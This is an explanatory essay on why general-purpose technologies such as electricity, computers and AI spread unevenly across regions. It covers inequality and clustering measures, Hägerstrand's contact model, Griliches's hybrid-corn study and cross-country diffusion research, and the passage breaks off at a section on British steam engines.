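# How New General-Purpose Technologies Spread Across Regions, and Why Some Places Adopt Early and Others Late

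## Measuring where a technology is adopted, and why places might differ

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. Steam power, electricity, the computer, the internet and artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the concept in a 1995 article, *General Purpose Technologies*. These technologies can change a whole economy, but some regions adopted them years or decades before others. Economists, geographers and sociologists have measured those gaps and tried to explain them.

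Each part of the definition bears on geography. Because many industries use the technology, almost every region has some possible use for it, so a region's failure to adopt it needs explaining, whereas a region without looms may simply have no textile industry. Because the technology keeps improving, late adopters get a better version than early adopters did, and waiting can be sensible. And because users have to invent things around it, a place may have the technology for years before it benefits much. The pace has also varied. Daepp and Counts (2024), in *The Emerging AI Divide in the United States*, point out that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to centuries to spread widely, whereas many recent AI models were open to anyone with a stable internet connection within months of being developed.

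### What to count

Adoption means first use by a person, a household, a firm or a place. A county's adoption rate is the share of its people, households or firms that have adopted. Adoption differs from depth of use, which is how intensively adopters use the technology, or for how advanced a purpose. A firm that uses the internet only for email and one that runs its purchasing and deliveries over it both count as adopters. Adoption also differs from jobs in producing the technology, since a town can have electric light in every house without employing anyone to make generators.

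Research on the "digital divide", the gap between those who benefit from digital tools and those who do not, makes similar distinctions. Daepp and Counts distinguish access to devices and connections, the conversion of access into use, and the resulting benefit or harm. A region can lead on one of these and trail on another, so saying that it "leads in AI" means little unless the reader knows what was measured. Researchers often cannot measure what they care about directly, so they use a proxy. Daepp and Counts used searches for ChatGPT as a share of all searches on Microsoft's Bing, which includes people who searched once out of curiosity but misses daily users who go straight to the site.

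The share of people in a place who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few people adopt at first, then adoption speeds up, and finally it slows as the remaining non-adopters become few or turn out to have no use for the technology. Economists usually fit this curve with a logistic equation. A place can lag because adoption starts late, rises slowly, or levels off at a lower share, and a single year's figures are not enough to tell which.

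They can also mislead about whether a gap is closing. If two counties follow identical curves, one some years behind the other, the leader might be at 4 percent when the laggard is at 1 percent. Later they might be at 60 and 27 percent, and later still at 95 and 82. The gap in percentage points widens from 3 to 33, then narrows to 13, while the ratio of the leader's rate to the laggard's falls throughout, from 4 to 2.2 to 1.2. Between the first two dates, one researcher could correctly report divergence using percentage points, and another could correctly report convergence using the ratio.

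### Inequality and clustering

The simplest geographical measure divides a place's share of all use by its share of the people who might use the technology. A value above 1 means that use per head is above average. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, publishes an index of this kind for countries, based on their working-age populations. The same measure can be used within a country. Anthropic (2026) reported that five American states together accounted for 50 percent of the country's Claude use and 38 percent of its working-age people, which gives a ratio of about 1.3. Because the ratio is based on the volume of use, it doesn't separate how many people use the technology from how much each person uses it. A ratio of 1.3 could mean more users, or the same number of users doing more.

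To sum up the differences among many places in a single number, researchers often turn to the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when all places are equal and approaches 1 when one place has everything. If x stands for a place's adoption rate, x̄ for the average and n for the number of places, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient is the average difference between every pair of places, divided by twice the mean. Suppose six counties have adoption rates of 40, 40, 40, 10, 10 and 10 percent, for a mean of 25. Nine pairs of counties differ, each by 30 points, and the formula counts each pair in both directions, so the numerator is 18 × 30 = 540. The denominator is 2 × 6² × 25 = 1,800, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.30.

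Two features of this number matter when comparing technologies. It does not change if every rate doubles, so counties at 80 and 20 percent are as unequal by this measure as counties at 40 and 10 percent. In its plain form, it also gives every county the same weight, whether it has five thousand residents or five million.

The Gini coefficient also does not depend on where the counties are. Rearranging the row as 40, 10, 40, 10, 40, 10 leaves the coefficient at 0.30, because the pairs of values are the same. Rey's *Spatial Inequality* shows this with output per head in Mexico's 31 states and Mexico City in 2000. Randomly reassigning the real figures among the states produced a completely different map but left the Gini coefficient at 0.258.

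Moran's I measures what the Gini coefficient leaves out, namely whether neighbours resemble each other:

$$I = \frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here w<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if places i and j share a border and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the weights. For each pair of neighbours, the formula multiplies their deviations from the mean. The product is positive if both places are on the same side of the mean and negative if they are on opposite sides. The statistic is the average of these products, divided by the variance.

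Every rate in the six counties is 15 points from the mean, so the variance is 225 and the product for each pair of neighbors is either 225 or −225. The row has five borders. In the first arrangement, four of them join counties with the same rate and one joins a 40 to a 10, so the average product is (4 × 225 − 225) / 5, or 135. Dividing by the variance gives a Moran's I of 0.6. In the alternating arrangement, all five borders join a 40 to a 10, so the average product is −225 and Moran's I is −1.

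| | 40, 40, 40, 10, 10, 10 | 40, 10, 40, 10, 40, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Moran's I | 0.6 | −1 |
| Unequal pairs that share a border | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Inequality is therefore distinct from clustering, and the last row of the table shows how the two are related. Rey splits the Gini coefficient into differences between neighbouring places and differences between non-neighbouring places. In Mexico, non-neighbouring pairs accounted for 90 percent of all the differences, compared with the 86 percent expected under random placement, and none of the random maps in the test matched that share.

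The meaning of a Moran's I of 0.6 depends on the number of places and on the definition of a neighbour. Anselin's textbook chapter *13.5 Moran's I* gives the value expected under pure chance as −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of places. For six counties that is −0.2. Three 40s and three 10s can be arranged in a row in twenty ways, and two of them reach 0.6, so chance alone would produce a value that high one time in ten. With many more places, a much smaller value can be convincing evidence of clustering. Daepp and Counts found 0.26 for ChatGPT searches across American counties, and chance would produce a value that high less than one time in a thousand.

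A common alternative way to weight neighbours gives each county's neighbours a combined weight of 1, so the counties at the ends of the row put full weight on their only neighbour. This raises Moran's I from 0.6 to 0.67 without any change in adoption. Anselin shows that the choice of neighbours also matters for income in 77 districts of Chicago. Moran's I is 0.60 if neighbours are districts that touch and 0.47 if they are the eight nearest, but the second result is stronger relative to what chance would produce. Comparing Moran's I values directly therefore cannot show whether adoption was more clustered in a study of steam engines or in a study of search engines.

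Moran's I is also a single number for a whole map, so it does not show where the clusters are. To locate them, researchers use the Getis-Ord statistic, usually the version written G*. It takes the total for a place and its neighbours, subtracts the total they would have if each were average, and divides by the standard deviation expected by chance. Daepp and Counts follow the usual convention of calling a place a hot spot if its score is above 1.96 and a cold spot if its score is below −1.96.

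In the first arrangement of the six counties, the second county and its two neighbours total 120, while three average counties would total 75. Dividing the difference of 45 by the spread expected by chance, about 20, gives a score of 2.24, which makes the second county a hot spot. The fifth county scores −2.24, which makes it a cold spot. In the alternating row, every county scores between −0.75 and 0.75.

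That 2.24 is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The cut-off of 1.96 should flag a county by chance one time in twenty, counting hot and cold spots together. With six counties, the second one is in the middle of three 40s or three 10s in two of the twenty possible arrangements, or one time in ten. Esri, which makes mapping software, advises against running the test on fewer than 30 places and recommends rates over raw counts, since a map of raw counts mostly shows where people live. If 3,000 counties are tested at this cut-off, about 150 will look hot or cold even if adoption is random.

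A place can be a hot spot without having high adoption itself, because its score depends heavily on its neighbours. Anselin's companion chapter, *17.4 Getis-Ord Statistics*, includes an example from the Mexican state of Oaxaca in which 12 of 54 hot spots had low values themselves and high values around them.

### Candidate explanations

The simplest explanation for a regional gap is that places differ in their mix of industries, occupations and age groups. If programmers everywhere use AI at the same rate, a state with more programmers will show more use, even if nothing else about the state affects adoption. Anthropic found that states with more computer and mathematical workers tend to use Claude more, which fits this explanation but does not establish that it accounts for the whole gap.

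In a contact model, non-adopters learn of the technology by meeting adopters, and they meet nearby people more often, so adoption should spread gradually outward from where it began. In an explanation based on profit and supply, people adopt first where the technology is most profitable, and makers and dealers go first where they expect the most sales. A region may then adopt late because nobody has yet offered it a suitable version. Missing infrastructure can prevent adoption even where it would be profitable. For example, a farm that power lines don't reach cannot plug in an electric motor.

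Human capital, the education and skills of a place's workers, may matter because somebody has to judge a new technology and work out what to do with it. Peer effects occur when adoption by neighbours, friends or colleagues changes a person's own chance of adopting. They overlap with contact but are broader. Someone who has known about email for years may sign up only when friends do, because they then have someone to write to or ask for help. Agglomeration covers the gains that firms and workers get from being near many others, through shared suppliers, better matching of workers to jobs, and learning. It is a leading possible explanation for why jobs in a technology might stay in a few cities after its use has spread everywhere.

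Several of these can operate at once, and they reinforce one another. For example, skilled workers make a technology more profitable, the profit attracts dealers, and the dealers' first customers tell their neighbours about it.

### Why a map cannot settle the question

People in the block of three counties at 40 percent may have copied each other. The counties may instead have similar populations that would have adopted the technology even in complete isolation, or one power company may serve all three. Anselin calls the first case true contagion and the other two apparent contagion, and notes that the pattern alone is not enough to tell which process produced it.

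The economist Charles Manski gave the difficulty its usual name, the reflection problem, and its standard treatment in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski 2006) explains the name with a comparison. Someone who knows nothing about optics and sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell, however long they watch, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or both respond to something else.

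Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, uses a teenager's school results to distinguish three reasons why members of a group might behave alike. If the teenager does better because classmates are doing better, the interaction is endogenous, which is what "peer effect" usually means. If the teenager does better because classmates come from richer families, whatever their own results, the interaction is contextual. If the whole class does well because it has a good teacher or its members have similar backgrounds, the similarity is a correlated effect and involves no social influence.

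Numbers make the problem plainer. Suppose that in the three leading counties 40 percent of people are graduates, and in the other three 10 percent. Here are three imaginary worlds:

- Every graduate adopts and nobody else does.
- A person's chance of adopting is half the county's adoption rate, plus 50 percentage points for a graduate.
- A person's chance of adopting is half the county's share of graduates, plus 50 percentage points for a graduate.

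All three worlds produce adoption of 40 percent in the leading counties and 10 percent in the others. In the world where people respond to the adoption rate, that rate is both an input to the calculation and its result, since 40 percent is half of 40 plus half of 40. Even perfectly precise county-level measurements could not distinguish the three worlds.

A survey of individuals would rule out the world in which only graduates adopt, because it would find that 70 percent of graduates and 20 percent of everyone else in the leading counties had adopted. It could not distinguish between the other two worlds, since both would produce exactly those figures when a county's adoption rate equals its share of graduates. Nor could it rule out a third possibility, that the leading counties might have better telephone lines, which raise everyone's chance of adopting.

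The difference affects how much a policy changes adoption. Suppose a subsidy directly adds 10 percentage points to adoption in a county. If people respond to the graduates around them or to better lines, the total effect stays at 10 points. If they respond to adoption itself, the effect grows as new adopters persuade others, who persuade others in turn. When each extra percentage point of local adoption raises everyone's chance of adopting by β points, with β between 0 and 1, the total effect is the direct effect multiplied by 1/(1 − β). With β = 0.5, the subsidy's total effect is 20 points.

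All of this assumes that the researcher knows whose behaviour people respond to. Manski's 1991 working paper, an earlier version of the argument, shows that data on behaviour cannot reveal that either. A farmer might watch the rest of the county, a few relatives, or the largest farms in the next state. County borders are convenient for statisticians, but there is no particular reason to expect influence to follow them.

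Better evidence has to come from sources other than the map. Manski recommends running controlled experiments and carefully asking people how others affect them. Records of who knows whom can also help. If a friend's friend is a stranger to me, that stranger's circumstances can affect me only through the friend, which sometimes lets a researcher isolate the friend's influence. Blume, Brock, Durlauf and Jayaraman (2013) worked out what researchers can learn under different assumptions about how much of the network they know.

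Dates of adoption are easier to find, and they can be evidence against an explanation. If distant places with similar farms or factories adopted in the same year, while the places between them waited, contact with nearby adopters does not explain the order well. Dates are weaker evidence that such contact did matter. A county that adopts just after its neighbour may have learned from it, but a dealer who works through a district one county at a time would produce the same pattern.

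## Farm innovations: spread by contact or by profit

Research in the 1950s on improved pasture and hybrid corn gave the study of how technologies spread its two rival models. The Swedish geographer Torsten Hägerstrand explained the spread of new farm practices, such as improved pasture, by who was likely to talk to whom. The American economist Zvi Griliches explained the spread of hybrid corn by how much farmers and seed companies stood to earn from it. Neither innovation was a general-purpose technology, since each served one purpose on one kind of farm, but later studies of electricity, computers and the internet draw on both models.

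### Hägerstrand's simulation

Hägerstrand published his study in Swedish in 1953, and an English translation, *Innovation Diffusion as a Spatial Process*, followed in 1967. He wanted to explain why maps of many different things show a dense core with a thinning border, a pattern he called a "nebula" distribution. In *A Monte Carlo Approach to Diffusion* (1965), he granted that no single process explains every such pattern, but he singled out the spread of techniques and ideas through social contacts as especially important.

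Hägerstrand's best-known case was a subsidy that the Swedish government offered to farmers who improved their pasture. The first farmers to take it up were clustered together, and later ones tended to be close by. He called this the neighbourhood effect, meaning that a farmer is more likely to adopt an innovation if nearby farmers already have.

He built a simulation to find out whether conversation alone could produce such maps. Williams (1968), in *On Some Aspects of Models for the Analysis of Spatial Processes*, lists the rules of the simplest version:

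- At the start, one person has the innovation.
- Anyone who hears of it adopts it at once.
- News passes only when two people meet.
- At regular intervals every adopter tells one other person, who may already have adopted.
- The chance of telling a particular person falls with distance.

To run the simulation, a researcher divides the map into equal squares, notes how many people live in each, and places a smaller grid on top, centred on an adopter. This smaller grid, which Hägerstrand called the mean information field, gives the probability that the adopter's next conversation will be with someone in each square. Nobody had records of farmers' conversations, so he estimated the probabilities from telephone traffic and from how far people moved house. His grid was five squares by five, and an adopter had about a 44 percent chance of talking to someone in their own square.

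A three-by-three field from MacKinnon (1975), in *Geographical Diffusion Processes*, is easier to work by hand. The adopter's own square has a 40 percent chance, each square that shares a side with it has 10 percent, and each square that touches it only at a corner has 5 percent. To turn these chances into random draws, give each square a matching share of the numbers from 00 to 99:

| | West | Middle | East |
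|---|---|---|---|
| North | 00–04 | 05–14 | 15–19 |
| Middle | 20–29 | 30–69 | 70–79 |
| South | 80–84 | 85–94 | 95–99 |

In a simple example, the map is five squares by five, with ten farmers in each square and one adopter in the centre. In the first round the adopter draws the number 73, which means they talk to someone in the square to the east. A second draw picks one of the ten farmers there, who adopts, bringing the total to two adopters.

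In the second round, both adopters talk to someone. The original adopter draws 41, which selects the centre square, and tells one of the other nine farmers there, who adopts. The eastern adopter draws 22, which selects the centre square to the west, but the second draw picks the original adopter, so this conversation produces no new adopter. After two rounds there are three adopters, two in the centre and one to the east.

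Different random numbers would give a different map, but some maps are much more likely than others. The square just east of the centre has a 24 percent chance of containing an adopter after two rounds. The next square east has only a 1.5 percent chance, because news can reach it only by going east twice (10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent), or by going north-east and then south-east, or the reverse (a quarter of 1 percent each). The neighbourhood effect therefore appears even though the farmers in the two squares do not differ.

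The simulation also produces the S-shaped curve, because almost every early conversation reaches someone who hasn't adopted, while later ones increasingly reach people who already have.

### Resistance, barriers and real maps

Farmers do not usually change their methods when they first hear of a new one. DeTemple (1970), in *A Space Preference Approach to the Determination of Individual Contact Fields*, explains that Hägerstrand treated adoption as a learning process, in which a person adopts after gathering enough information to overcome a resistance to change. Hägerstrand thought newspapers and radio were useful for making people aware of an innovation, but that other people did most of the persuading, so he left the mass media out of his simulation.

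Resistance slows the start of adoption and makes early adopters more tightly clustered. If every farmer in the worked example must hear the news twice before adopting, and the original adopter tells one person per round, there is a new adopter after two rounds only if the same farmer hears it both times. The chance of that is about 2.3 percent, and when it happens, the farmer lives in the original adopter's own square in nearly four cases out of five.

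Barriers such as lakes and forests lower the chance of contact between particular squares. Williams describes later work by Robert Yuill, who distinguished barriers that absorb a message, barriers that reflect it and barriers that let some messages through. If a lake stopped half the conversations between the centre square and its eastern neighbour, the chance of contact would fall from 10 percent to 5 percent, the same as for a corner square.

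Hägerstrand then compared simulated maps with the real ones and found that clusters grew outward in much the same way in both. A replication in the Computational Model Library, *Torsten Hägerstrand's Spatial Innovation Diffusion Model*, includes his two main set-ups. One gives every square the same population to show how the process works in principle. The other varies the population between squares to try to recreate the pasture case.

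That is weaker support than it may seem. *Analytical Alternatives to the Monte Carlo Simulation of Spatial Diffusion* (1975) points out that a single simulated map is a sample of one from all the maps the same rules could produce, so a good or bad match might be luck. Researchers need many runs to learn which features of the map the rules reliably produce.

Direct tests of the neighbourhood effect did not support it. The geographer Andrew Cliff reanalysed Hägerstrand's data from the Asby district and, according to DeTemple, found no neighbourhood effect with either of two statistical methods. DeTemple tried one of those methods on 148 farmers around Collins, Iowa, who began using the weedkiller 2,4-D between 1946 and 1955. For each year, he divided the farmers who had not yet adopted into those with an adopter among their nearest neighbours and those without, then compared how many in each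 group adopted next. He repeated this for the nearest one, two, three and four neighbours, which gave 32 comparisons. None was statistically significant, and only 15 pointed in the direction Hägerstrand's theory predicts.

DeTemple's test could have missed a modest effect, because a sample of 148 farms over ten years includes few adoptions in any one year. The farmers also all used the same small trading area, where a farmer might easily know someone ten miles away better than the person next door. DeTemple limited his conclusion to the scale he tested. The results count against the idea that farmers copy whoever lives closest, but they don't show whether news travels more easily within a district than between districts.

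Williams had a different objection, that the simulation applies the same mean information field everywhere. Estimates suggest that contact falls with distance faster in some places than in others. Doubling the distance cut contact to about a third in rural Asby and to about an eighth in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where researchers measured everyday trips. City dwellers have more people to meet nearby, so they need not travel as far.

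### Large towns and suppliers

Hägerstrand knew that innovations spread outward from farm to farm but also jump between large towns, reaching the smaller places around each town later. "The urban hierarchy canalizes the course of diffusion," he wrote, with "short circuits" to important places further away. In his account, some people have only local contacts, some also have regional ones, and a few have international ones. An idea can cross a country through a few people with distant contacts and then spread locally from each of them.

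The two processes can combine, so towns do not always adopt an innovation in order of size. Being close to a big city also helps. MacKinnon gives the example of Brazil, where a very small town within 100 kilometres of Rio de Janeiro may adopt an innovation long before a much larger town in Amazonia.

The farm simulation did not include the ranks of towns. Hägerstrand recognised that they mattered, but researchers at the time did not know enough about how people used towns of different sizes to model them. DeTemple tried to do so by simulating the spread of Harvestore silos, expensive sealed feed stores that farmers in north-east Iowa bought between 1950 and 1967. In his simulation, farmers choose which towns to visit according to preferences he estimated from survey answers, then meet other farmers there at random. The simulated pattern was statistically compatible with the real one. But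 farmers can meet silo dealers in a town as easily as other farmers, so the match does not show which kind of contact spread the silos.

In work from 1966, the American geographer Lawrence Brown objected that the spread of commercial and manufactured goods often did not fit a pattern of personal contact. He proposed that the explanation was missing two "market factors": where distributors decide to sell and where potential buyers shop. He developed the argument in his 1981 book *Innovation Diffusion*. Before anyone can adopt a product, a company or public agency has to decide where to open outlets, what to charge and whom to tell, so people can only choose from what these suppliers offer them.

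Brown's account changes what late adoption implies about a region. In Hägerstrand's simulation, farmers who have not adopted an innovation either haven't heard enough about it or are resisting it. In Brown's account, they may be well informed and keen to adopt it, but live outside every dealer's territory.

MacKinnon applies the same reasoning to jumps between towns. New ideas may reach big cities first because people there have more contacts, but a big city is also a safer place to launch a product. It has enough customers to cover the fixed costs and offers some protection if the product disappoints. As suppliers learn to make and sell the product more cheaply, smaller towns become worth serving.

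### Griliches and hybrid corn

Griliches had already made supply central to *Hybrid Corn*, his 1957 study of American corn (maize). Hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing selected lines of corn, yielded substantially more than the older varieties. But seed saved from a hybrid crop loses much of that advantage, so farmers had to buy new seed every year, which created a business for seed companies.

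A hybrid suited to Iowa might not grow well in Alabama. Griliches therefore described hybrid corn as a method of inventing, which breeders had to apply again for each region. Farmers in Alabama had to wait until someone bred a suitable hybrid, however much they had heard about Iowa's success.

For each state, and for smaller districts within states, Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids:

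$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here P is the share in year t and K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. The number b sets how fast the share rises, and a moves the curve earlier or later. Because a is hard to interpret by itself, Griliches converted it into a start date, the year hybrids reached 10 percent of their ceiling.

Griliches could use these numbers to measure a late start, a slow rise and a low ceiling separately. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 2 ln 9 / b years, or about 4.4 / b, where b is the growth rate. Iowa's b was about 1, so this rise took a little over four years. Alabama's b was about half that, so the rise took almost nine years. Alabama also started roughly a decade later and levelled off at a lower share.

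Griliches attributed the start date mainly to the profits of seed producers. Producers went first to places where farmers grew a lot of corn close together, because likely sales there were large compared with the cost of breeding a local hybrid and setting up a sales network. Public agricultural research stations also put more effort into hybrids where corn was an important crop. A district tended to start earlier if a neighbouring district had started early. Griliches's explanation was that a hybrid bred for one district often needed little or no further breeding to suit its neighbour, though contact between farmers could also produce this pattern.

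Speed and ceiling depended more on farmers' profits. Suppose that hybrids raise yields by 20 percent everywhere. A farmer with 100 acres yielding 50 bushels per acre gains 1,000 bushels a year, while a farmer with 15 acres yielding 15 bushels per acre gains 45. The first farmer has a strong reason to find out about hybrids quickly, but the second may reasonably wait or never adopt them. Griliches found that adoption was faster where the gain per acre was larger and farms grew more corn, and that ceilings were lower where corn was a marginal crop.

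His evidence is strongest on when adoption began, because farmers depended on the supply of suitable seed. It is less conclusive on how fast adoption spread, because states with large, productive corn farms also differed in wealth, credit and probably access to advice. A comparison of state averages cannot fully separate the effect of profit from these other advantages.

### The argument with the sociologists

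Rural sociologists had studied the same crop and reached a different conclusion. In 1943 Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross published interviews with 259 farmers in two Iowa communities, all but two of whom had adopted hybrid corn by 1941. Farmers had most often first heard of it from salesmen, but they most often said neighbours had persuaded them to adopt it. Griliches did not deny that personality, education and social position affected individual farmers, but he argued that such differences largely cancel out when one compares whole regions over long periods, leaving economic differences as the main explanation.

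Lowell Brandner and Murray Straus replied in the journal *Rural Sociology* in 1959 with a study of hybrid sorghum in Kansas. Farmers who already knew hybrid corn took up the new crop readily, even in areas where it was less profitable than elsewhere. Brandner and Straus concluded that an innovation's similarity to what farmers already did could matter more than profit. Griliches answered in 1960 that there was no need to choose between the two explanations, because experience with one hybrid makes it cheaper and less risky to try another and so belongs in any sensible calculation of profit.

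In 1961 Eugene Havens and Everett Rogers argued that profitability could not explain adoption without the influence of farmers who had already adopted on those who had not. In 1962 Griliches called this another false choice. He argued that influence between farmers might well explain why adoption within an area follows an S-shaped curve, and that profitability could still explain why the curve is steeper in one area than in another.

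Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides studied different variation. Ryan and Gross's farmers lived in the same part of Iowa and could buy much the same seed, so regional differences in profitability could hardly explain why one adopted years before another. Griliches compared states, where profitability varied greatly and differences between individual farmers averaged out. They could both be right about what they measured. But the more Griliches counted information and experience as part of profit, the harder his claim became to disprove.

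A map of adoption cannot show whether contact or profit drove the spread either, since, as MacKinnon notes, the land may get gradually poorer in the same direction as news travels. But the two explanations call for different policies. If farmers lack information, a government can pay for demonstrations and advertising. If the technology would not be profitable for them, more advertising will achieve little, and the government may need to provide subsidies, better roads or a version suited to small farms.

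### Twenty technologies in 161 countries

Farm studies cover one simple product in one region, so they don't show whether distance slows the spread of technologies in general. *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology* (Comin, Dmitriev and Rossi-Hansberg, 2013) examined 20 technologies in 161 countries over about 140 years. These included railways, telegrams, cars, steelmaking methods, mobile phones and tractors, as well as three general-purpose technologies: electricity, computers and the internet. The paper measured each technology's use per person, for example in kilowatt-hours of electricity or number of tractors.

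For every country and year they calculated how far the country was from other countries' use of a technology:

$$S_{jct} = \sum_{k\neq c} d_{ck}\,x_{jkt}$$

Here x<sub>jkt</sub> is the logarithm of the use of technology j in country k in year t, and d<sub>ck</sub> is the distance from country c to country k in thousands of kilometres. Suppose one country is 1,000 kilometres from the leader and another is 5,000. If the leader's x rises by 2 and no other country's changes, the near country's S rises by 2 and the far country's by 10. A fast-rising S means a technology is growing mostly in distant places. If distance slows adoption, countries whose S rises fastest should adopt more slowly.

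The regression that tests this is

$$x_{jct} = \mu_{jc} + \lambda_{jt} + \beta_3 y_{ct} + \beta_4 S_{jct} + \beta_5 Y_{ct} + \varepsilon_{jct}$$

The term μ removes anything about a country that permanently affects its use of a given technology, such as mountains or remoteness. The term λ removes the worldwide trend in each technology. The country's own income per person is y, and Y is a distance-weighted measure of other countries' incomes, built like S. Without Y, a country might seem to benefit from having neighbours that use a technology when it actually benefits from having rich neighbours. The term ε contains everything else.

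The coefficient β<sub>4</sub> was negative, as the theory requires. A fall of one standard deviation in S was associated with a rise of 0.17 standard deviations in adoption. The effect of distance was about five times as large among rich countries as among poor ones. In a separate sample of the 15 countries with the earliest data for each technology, the effect remained after adding controls for secondary schooling, political competition and openness to trade.

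To explain the result, Comin and colleagues wrote down a contact model much like Hägerstrand's, with equations in place of random draws. People live along a line. If N(r, t) is the share of people at place r who have not adopted by time t, then after a short time h

$$N(r,t+h) = N(r,t)\left[\frac{\int_0^1 N(\ell,t)\,e^{-\delta|\ell-r|}\,d\ell}{\int_0^1 e^{-\delta|\ell-r|}\,d\ell}\right]^{\alpha h}$$

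The part in brackets is the chance that one meeting is with a non-adopter, with nearby places weighted more heavily. The exponent is the number of meetings. A person remains a non-adopter only if every meeting is with another non-adopter. A higher α means more meetings, and a higher δ means meetings are more local.

Comin and colleagues did not observe meetings, so they chose the values of α and δ that made distance matter about as much in the model as in the data in each year. For the median technology, δ was 1.31, which means that the chance of a meeting falls by 73 percent (1 − e<sup>−1.31</sup>) for every extra 1,000 kilometres, and by about 48 percent over 500 kilometres.

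The estimates behind that median vary implausibly widely. The same calculation gives a fall per 1,000 kilometres of 28 percent for the internet, 99 percent for telephones, 11 percent for air passengers and almost 100 percent for air freight, even though freight and passengers use the same airports and often the same aircraft. The estimates for single technologies therefore deserve little weight. They also depend on a simplified world of 15 evenly spaced countries on a line, with the leading country in the middle. Garetto (2012), in *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology*, a discussion of an earlier draft, showed that in two dimensions a technology spreads much faster from the centre of the map than from its edge.

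### Why the effect of distance fades

The contact model also predicts that distance matters less and less as a technology spreads. A person needs to learn about a technology only once and can then use it for life without meeting another adopter. Distance continues to matter for traded goods, because every new order has to travel just as far.

A simple case shows how the gap closes. Take two places so far apart that their people never meet, and let α be 0.1 a year, about the median estimate. One place starts with 1 percent adoption and the other with 0.1 percent. With no contact between them, the equation gives these figures:

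| Years since the start | Leading place | Lagging place | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 25 | 11.5% | 1.2% | 9.5 |
| 50 | 77.5% | 13.8% | 5.6 |
| 75 | 100% | 83.6% | 1.2 |

The lagging place catches up because the leader runs out of people to convert. Contact between the two places would only speed this up.

The data mostly fit. Comin and colleagues estimated the effect of distance separately for each year and then fitted a curve to the results. For 19 of the 20 technologies, distance slowed adoption among the 15 early adopters at first and mattered less later. In the full sample, this was true of 13 of the 20. Among the early adopters, though, the effect often shrank without disappearing. For both telephones and the internet, the fitted curve levels off at about a third of its starting value. Comin and colleagues attribute the remaining effect partly to technologies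 that had not finished spreading and partly to the way the regression handles permanent differences between countries.

The fading effect of distance doesn't show whether technology spreads by contact or by profit, though it does distinguish technology from trade. If seed companies reach remote states later, and all states eventually have the same ceiling, distance will also matter in the middle of the process and not at the end. Griliches's equation with different start dates produces this pattern without any conversation between farmers. Garetto made the related point that nobody in the contact model makes a decision. People adopt automatically when they meet an adopter, so the model doesn't show what a government or company could do to speed up adoption.

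Comin and colleagues also acknowledge that some omitted cause could explain their results. Their controls address the reflection problem only imperfectly, and with so many countries and technologies they could not find a source of change in other countries' adoption that was unrelated to everything else. But they argue that the omitted cause would have to differ from one technology to the next, follow geography and fade over time. The countries that adopted one technology quickly were often not the ones that adopted another quickly, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.19. Australia, for example, was slow with air freight and tractors but fast with railways. A general advantage such as good government would not produce that pattern.

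Brown's suppliers would meet all three conditions, because a manufacturer's sales network is specific to its product, often grows outward from the home market, and stops making a difference once it reaches everywhere. North-south distance slowed adoption much more than east-west distance, although tractors were the only farm technology on the list. This result also fits poorly with a simple account in which technologies spread when people meet. Comin and colleagues suggest that ancient crops may have spread along lines of latitude and left behind trade routes that later technologies followed, but they did not test the idea. If it is right, their measure of distance partly reflects old commercial ties.

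### Earlier arrival and a wider gap in use

A country can get a technology soon after its invention and still use very little of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured the timing of arrival separately from the extent of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries over the past two centuries. For each technology, they fitted a curve with the same basic shape in every country but let it shift horizontally and vertically. A shift to the right means the technology arrived later, and a shift downward means the country uses less of it even in the long run, after allowing for income.

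The average lag between invention and arrival was 42 years. Countries outside the West used technologies about half as intensively as Western countries, among which Comin and Mestieri count Japan. By comparing older inventions with newer ones, they found that poor countries now receive new technologies much sooner after rich countries than they did in the nineteenth century, but that the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has grown.

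Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity combines how many producers in a country use a technology with how much of it each one uses, so it is broader than depth of use. They estimated the lags from how sharply each curve bends, since a technology's use grows fastest just after it arrives. An error in the assumed shape of the curve would affect the dates.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. According to Comin and Mestieri's model, changes in when technologies arrived and how intensively they were used would by themselves have multiplied the income gap by 2.9, about three quarters of the actual increase. Late arrival accounts for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use accounts for the divergence in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why the gap in use grew.

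A basic contact model cannot explain a lasting gap in adoption between places, because in that model everyone everywhere eventually adopts and all adopters count the same. Griliches's equation at least allows for such a gap, since each place can have its own ceiling on adoption. In his study, the ceiling was lower where corn was a marginal crop and the gain from better seed was small, and more conversation between farmers would not have raised it much.

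## Steam engines in eighteenth-century Britain

Steam engines are a useful early test of the contact and profit models because historians have a detailed list of the engines built in Britain before 1801. Two rival designs, Thomas Newcomen's and James Watt's, were on sale in the last quarter of the century and spread differently.

### Two engines and the price of coal

Newcomen developed his engine in the early 1710s to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed a piston down into the partial vacuum. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod. Every stroke cooled the cylinder, so the next steam had to reheat it, which wasted a lot of coal. Watt's engine, which entered service in 1775, condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. Newcomen's engine was too jerky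 to drive machinery well, so some mill owners used it to pump water over a water wheel, which turned the machines. Watt's later double-acting engine pushed the piston in both directions and ran smoothly enough to drive cotton-spinning machines.

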